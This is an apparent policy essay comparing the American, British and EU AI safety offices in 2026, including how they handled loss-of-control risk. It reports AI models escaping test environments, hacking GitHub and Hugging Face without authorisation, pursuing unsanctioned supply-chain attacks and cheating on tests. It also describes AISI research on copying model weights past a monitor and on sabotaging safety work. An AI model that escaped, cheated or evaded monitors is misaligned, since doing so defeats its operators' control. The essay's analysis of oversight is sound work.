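CAISI is the best candidate for the work. The AI Action Plan gave NIST, including CAISI, the lead in building AI into incident response, as Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, told a NIST workshop in May that more than 400 people attended. NIST's report on the event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. But the report, which came out in November, after the break-ins, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

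Kimi K3 is the hardest case. CAISI and AISI tested its hacking ability in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In August the model escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, according to a researcher whom Khanna cites. A test of hacking ability would not necessarily show whether a model tends to leave the environment its operator put it in. And since anyone can download K3, Moonshot's good intentions and an American accord on self-policing would not constrain most of the people running it. Khanna asked the Commerce Department in his letter how it would prevent similar incidents, but his first question was about CAISI's leadership, and two of the four were more about China than about controlling models.

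### Secrecy and central direction

The administration has only partly explained its reasons. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) defends the June order as an "early look" at powerful models that raises the government's awareness of security risks without creating a licence. The *Journal* linked the publishing pause to fears that people would use Mythos and similar models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A fuller case would be that attackers can use a public benchmark to choose a model, developers can use it to decide what to train for, and officials who find a model with a new hacking skill need time to repair networks before the skill becomes public.

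There is also a case for central direction. In May Trump called off the signing of an earlier order at the last minute, while Commerce officials, security officials and pro-industry aides disagreed with one another. Putting CAISI's leaders near the people who decide would shorten such disputes. Some people told the Associated Press that it could also bring the centre more prominence and money, and such a small office might well accept central direction in return.

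Critics fear that White House officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests weaken trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. Budd, who agrees with much of the administration's policy, made a narrower complaint about publishing.

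There is a good argument for keeping details of new attacks secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the framework, because knowing who may join a scheme and which official decides does not help a hacker. The argument for secrecy also does not explain why CAISI could publish an assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking skill, when any criminal can download that model, but not one of an American model behind its developer's safeguards. The more likely reason is that American developers volunteer their models and would not welcome a bad public report. The argument for central direction is stronger, since the infighting was real, but central direction needs some protection for inconvenient results, and the administration has not described any.

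### Scoring the seven predictions

1. **A new office first claims work that nobody else does.** This holds for CAISI, which built its position on testing models before release. The Super Intelligence Force took up coordination, which White House advisers were already doing, but the president chose that task for it, so it is a poor test.

2. **Established agencies fight for what touches their core task.** This holds well. The NSA went after hacking tests and the models that do best on them, and no agency fought to own loss of control. The quarrel over CAISI's work also began in earnest only when Mythos made it prominent, as Finke's findings on the European Commission would suggest.

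3. **An office sheds tasks that make enemies.** The missing reports on American models would fit, but White House officials were giving CAISI orders by June, and nobody has said publicly who chose what to leave out. The loss of the censorship findings fits badly. Trump's own plan had asked for them and a leading Democrat wanted them back, so they had few enemies in Washington.

4. **Agencies cooperate where both gain and neither becomes replaceable.** This holds so far. CAISI worked with AISI on Kimi K3 and with the NSA and CISA on the October guidance. The prediction also expected CAISI and the NSA to fall out once the NSA got models directly from companies, but the NSA's tests are secret, so an outsider can't tell whether that point has come.

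5. **An office without a statute depends on its host.** Mostly right. Commerce could share or give away control of CAISI without asking Congress, and by its own official's account it did. But the prediction also made the host the only likely defender of such an office. A Republican senator, a Democratic congressman and the developer of GPT-6 all spoke up for CAISI. Their support did not get it a director.

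6. **Tasks with measurable output displace those without.** There is some support, since the classified benchmark measures hacking alone and CAISI's public assessments are mostly scores. On the other side, the centre helped to write the October guidance on control incidents. The best evidence would be how its staff divide their time, and that is not public. The June order also narrowed the scheme in one stroke, while the prediction describes something gradual.

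7. **The description of the threat decides which agency takes it, and "security" brings secrecy.** The secrecy half holds: a classified threshold and an unpublished framework arrived within four months of Mythos. The break-ins are a fair test of the other half, because officials could have treated them as defective products. They treated them as cybersecurity incidents, and two cybersecurity agencies helped to write the guidance. The Super Intelligence Force points the other way. Trump presented its work as a matter of national leadership and better lives for Americans, and gave it to the head of the intelligence agencies anyway. One person whom Gold quotes calls Clayton "hyper-competent", so the president may simply have picked someone he trusted.

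## What the British and European AI offices have done

In late November 2026, while CAISI had no permanent director, the directors of its British counterpart warned the prime minister in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He asked them to publish the letter. The two offices were founded in the same month of 2023 with similar aims. Neither has a statutory basis, and their governments removed "safety" from both names in 2025. The EU AI Office does have a statutory basis, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies. Loss of control has remained more firmly on the agenda in London and Brussels than in Washington, and comparing the three offices suggests some of the reasons.

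### The British institute before and after its change of name

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a research agenda about three months after ministers renamed the institute. The trade association techUK (2025) was describing the agenda by early May. *Our Research Agenda* divides AISI's work into eleven areas. Four concern misuse: hacking, dangerous science, crime, and the safeguards to stop models from helping with them. Three concern loss of control, two concern effects on society, and two concern methods of testing. The 2023 founding paper listed loss of control as one of four kinds of test. By this crude count, its share was about a quarter both before and after the renaming.

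The agenda describes the loss-of-control work in detail, though the number of headings on a topic does not show how many people worked on it. The autonomous systems team tested whether models had the skills they would need to escape their operators. It borrowed methods from nuclear and aviation engineers, who start with an accident and work back through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. To study whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the team broke the process into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to test them. In one, a model had to do an ordinary job while sending out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a second model noticing.

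The press release on the renaming had not mentioned the work of the control and alignment teams. The control team assumed that a model might be working against its operators and asked whether monitoring and restricted access would stop it. It built imitations of AI companies' internal computer systems and used them to study four kinds of sabotage, including theft of model weights and interference with safety research. The alignment team worked on stopping models from attempting harm, starting with mathematical arguments about whether training can make a system honest. It intended those arguments to apply to superintelligence too.

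The renaming did add a criminal misuse team and remove bias from the agenda, but a "human influence" team still studies the related questions of whether AI can manipulate people and whether users form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots.

The institute also grew from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, by the government's count. By the summer of 2026 it had more than 100, and they had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the science ministry that then hosted AISI. AISI says its budget is £66 million a year. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of a fund for outside alignment research, which had reached £27 million with money from its partners. Work on loss of control therefore expanded after ministers had left it out of their announcement.

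Two details point the other way. In 2025 AISI published its tests of self-copying under the label "Autonomous Systems", which had become "Cyber & Autonomous Systems" by March 2026. Prediction 6 is that tasks with countable results will displace the rest, soonest where both draw on the same staff, and the displacement might begin with a merger like this one. The ministry also singled out "cyber, chemistry and biology" from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in its summary of the year, although the report has a whole chapter on loss of control.

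By late 2026 the displacement had not happened. Between April and September, AISI published work on whether models would sabotage safety research, on weaknesses in the monitors that AI companies use internally, and on cheating by models. It found that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. A merged team can therefore learn something about control from a hacking test if someone checks how the model got its score. In September, AISI also reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

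These findings also count against prediction 3, that an office drops work that makes enemies. AISI depends on companies to volunteer their models, yet it published unflattering results that named them.

### The institute's own escape

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed a control incident of its own, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, while AISI was testing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons AISI drew, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October AISI published a further study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its target through software the target relies on.

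In this case AISI, a public body, explained why a model it had not built misbehaved, which is not the job of any American agency. But AISI was also investigating its own mistake, much as Anthropic had investigated its own models. An outside inquiry would have been better placed to judge whether AISI's precautions were good enough.

Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting, but it received no confirmation for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences, and the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained about this in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

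### Work with the Home Office and the cyber centre

The criminal misuse team is AISI's main link to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. With government partners, the team wrote questions that a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle from an employer without triggering its internal controls. It reworded each question many times, gave the versions to several models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or substantial help. The early tests used single written questions and measured whether a model would help, but not whether the help was any good. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists impersonation scams among the crimes that AI already assists.

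AISI's relations with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, matter more for turf. Hacking is central to GCHQ's work, so prediction 2 implies that it would fight to control the testing of models that can hack, as the NSA did. Instead, the two bodies share the work. They published joint advice on 30 March 2026 on how AI can help defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI also used models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems, and worked with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on a similar study.

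The largest joint product was Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the NCSC's help. They followed good security practice and, unlike the makers of most such tests, did not deliberately add a way in. They expected it to resist attack for some time.

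| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs; the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) warns that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, the models had to find and exploit flaws that the builders did not know about. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

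The arrangement supports prediction 4, that agencies cooperate where both gain and neither becomes replaceable. AISI has access to the models, and the NCSC knows how real networks are defended. The NCSC can also cite AISI's results when it tells companies to act. Ministers helped bring the arrangement about by giving AISI the testing before GCHQ had any reason to want it. The evidence counts against prediction 7. AISI has "security" in its name, but within weeks of the model's release it published the kind of result about an American model that CAISI has kept private.

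### No statute, and seventeen days without models

AISI still has no statutory basis, though a bill once seemed likely to provide one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports that the science ministry intended to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. No such law has followed. When asked about statutory powers for AISI in July 2025, a minister replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it (UK Parliament). Another minister gave much the same answer in October when asked about binding functions (UK Parliament).

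In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026). Prediction 5 is that an office without a statute will depend on its host, but here AISI depended on a foreign government with influence over the firms. A British law requiring testing before sale in Britain might not have changed that, because a company under pressure from Washington might have delayed its British launch.

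Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare for more such interruptions by doing work that does not require early access. For example, it could help British testing firms become trusted providers or research ways to verify what AI agents are doing. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly. Their advice resembles what Carpenter would expect from an office that can no longer rely on its unique asset, since the new work would give AISI another reason to be indispensable.

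Legislators have also asked whether voluntary cooperation is enough. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the AI minister what reporting rules applied and whether he was considering statutory ones. The letter also raised a concern about regulatory capture at a public research agency separate from AISI, questioning how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could chair the agency while taking a lobbying role with Anthropic.

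### What Burnham's speech changed

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Burnham's first appointments mixed safety with growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending cabinet while working jointly for the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department (Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*). Lord Vallance chairs a separate taskforce on using AI in public services and reports directly to the prime minister (UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*).

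In September, however, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and on 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the day should be "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read out passages from the letter by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's means of controlling them. The Straits Times reports that they also warned there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham also told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous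 six months combined.

Burnham set out four principles. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who might work inside the companies, must be able to check developers' work. Finally, AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. The first three principles bear directly on loss of control, which no British prime minister had made so central to policy since Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute.

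The speech gives AISI new tasks but no new powers. Besides its work on international standards, the institute will offer its skills to other countries. Companies may decline its evaluations. When Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the companies. A few days later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

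The new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham chairs, may matter more inside government. A cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government, so if this one acts on a warning from AISI, it could commit departments that would otherwise ignore the warning. However, the committee's job is to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and its members will also hear from Vallance's taskforce.

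According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million for three purposes: tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than seven times AISI's yearly budget, but the announcement gives no breakdown. If prediction 6 is right, most of the money will go to defences, because ministers can count their results.

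### The EU AI Office

The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff in five units. Only one unit is for AI safety, while others deal with regulation, research and helping European firms to use AI. The office buys some of the technical skill it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work to help it evaluate models, and one of the tender's six parts covered loss of control.

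The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the agents that had escaped from tests that summer gave it an early case. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request for information under the AI Act, but not for answering an informal letter vaguely.

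Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the companies here because it exempts models not yet on the market. They say a laboratory accident with an unreleased model is for the laboratory to handle, or for the police if the model breaks into somebody's computer. But the exemption ends when a company starts to sell the model, so it would not cover a later test of the same one. The Act also says that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, though that rule was meant for planned trials, and a model getting onto the internet by mistake is hardly one.

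The exemption is sensible in that researchers could not work if every experiment needed the Commission's approval, but it fits loss of control badly. Unlike a faulty medical product, which harms people after it is sold, an AI system can escape a laboratory and do harm before it becomes a product. If the lawyers are right, the office's strong powers do not cover the stage at which the known escapes happened. The Commission could still ask whether signatories had kept their promises under the Code of Practice, which covers a model's development.

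National authorities supervise most other uses of AI. Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys software that sorts emergency patients, built by a French firm on an American company's model. A French authority checks the software and the AI Office checks the model. If the American company refuses to give the French authority information it needs about the model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. If the American company had also built the software, the AI Office could supervise both.

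This division has caused less open friction than Europol did, partly because few national authorities had been testing frontier models when the Act assigned responsibilities, so they lost little. Boundary disputes have also been postponed, because the EU delayed most duties for high-risk uses, such as the hospital's, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Member states also kept responsibility for national security. If an escaped agent got into a defence ministry's network, that government would probably want its own cyber agency to lead the response, and the AI Office would deal only with the developer.

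### Why loss of control lasted in some offices

| | AISI | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | Alignment researchers in senior posts, and they stayed | Officials, helped by the independent experts who drafted the code | Had a leading alignment researcher; lost two directors in 2026 |
| Host | Science ministry, then Cabinet Office | The Commission's digital department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
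| Legal basis | None | AI Act | None |
| Political leadership | Let the research continue, then took up the subject | Agreed the law in 2024 | Stopped some publishing and, reportedly, took over management |
| Work on loss of control | Three of eleven research areas | One of four compulsory risks; reported investigations | Guidance on control incidents, some research on cheating |

The host department is the weakest explanation, because all three offices began under a department whose main business was promoting technology or industry, and AISI had built up its control and alignment teams before it moved to the Cabinet Office. Judging by its summary, the science ministry seems to have been more interested in AISI's other work, but it did not stop the alignment research.

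A legal basis was not necessary either, since AISI has none. In Brussels, though, the AI Act made addressing systemic risk a legal duty. This gave the drafters of the code a reason to list loss of control, and a new commissioner could not remove the duty with a press release. But the office could satisfy the Act by checking companies' paperwork without investigating further, and it will need people who can judge whether a developer's account of an escape is plausible.

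Founders and staff look more important. Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of a 2018 paper that proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. In 2025 AISI's alignment team was building its first safety argument on that idea. Paul Christiano, one of Irving's co-authors, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, but that institute did not develop a programme from the paper. It was small and its leaders kept leaving, so good founders were not enough.

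Political leadership seems to account for most of that difference. British ministers were not enthusiastic, but they did not interfere, while White House officials decided what CAISI could publish. Peter Kyle's press release did not mention the subject, and Burnham's team had other priorities. The alignment grants went out in between. This is consistent with Prediction 5, that a host will change an office only if it wants something different. The British case shows that an office without a statute can keep its aims under an indifferent government, but that office has not yet faced a hostile one.

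Three offices are too few to separate the four explanations cleanly. AISI also had far more money than CAISI, so it could work on alignment without taking staff away from its work on hacking. That larger budget may be an effect of political leadership, or it may be the simplest explanation.

### Did "security" protect the work or narrow it?

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, saw the renaming as a continuation. In remarks that Sims reported for Security Matters magazine, he said the institute had focused on security from the start. There is a good argument that the word "security" protected the office. Governments rarely cut security bodies for being alarmist, and the new name gave the Home Office and the intelligence agencies a reason to defend the budget. It also matched how some security officials already talked. The head of MI5 had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human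 oversight and control", words that a Conservative peer quoted in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). After that warning, the institute had little need to justify studying loss of control.

The opposing view is that the word "security" narrowed AISI's work. The AI Now Institute saw the change as a turn towards defence and argued that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into national security work. Bias did disappear from the agenda, where AISI also wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims. It left out the details of its work on dangerous science altogether. Even its definition of the risk from autonomous systems began with people misusing systems that then get out of control.

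Both views are partly right because they concern different subjects. The new name did not visibly harm research on loss of control, and it probably helped. Discrimination, which had no security agency that championed it, lost its place at the institute. Nobody can tell whether alignment research would have grown as fast under the old name, because the same ministers were also raising the institute's budget and hiring its staff.
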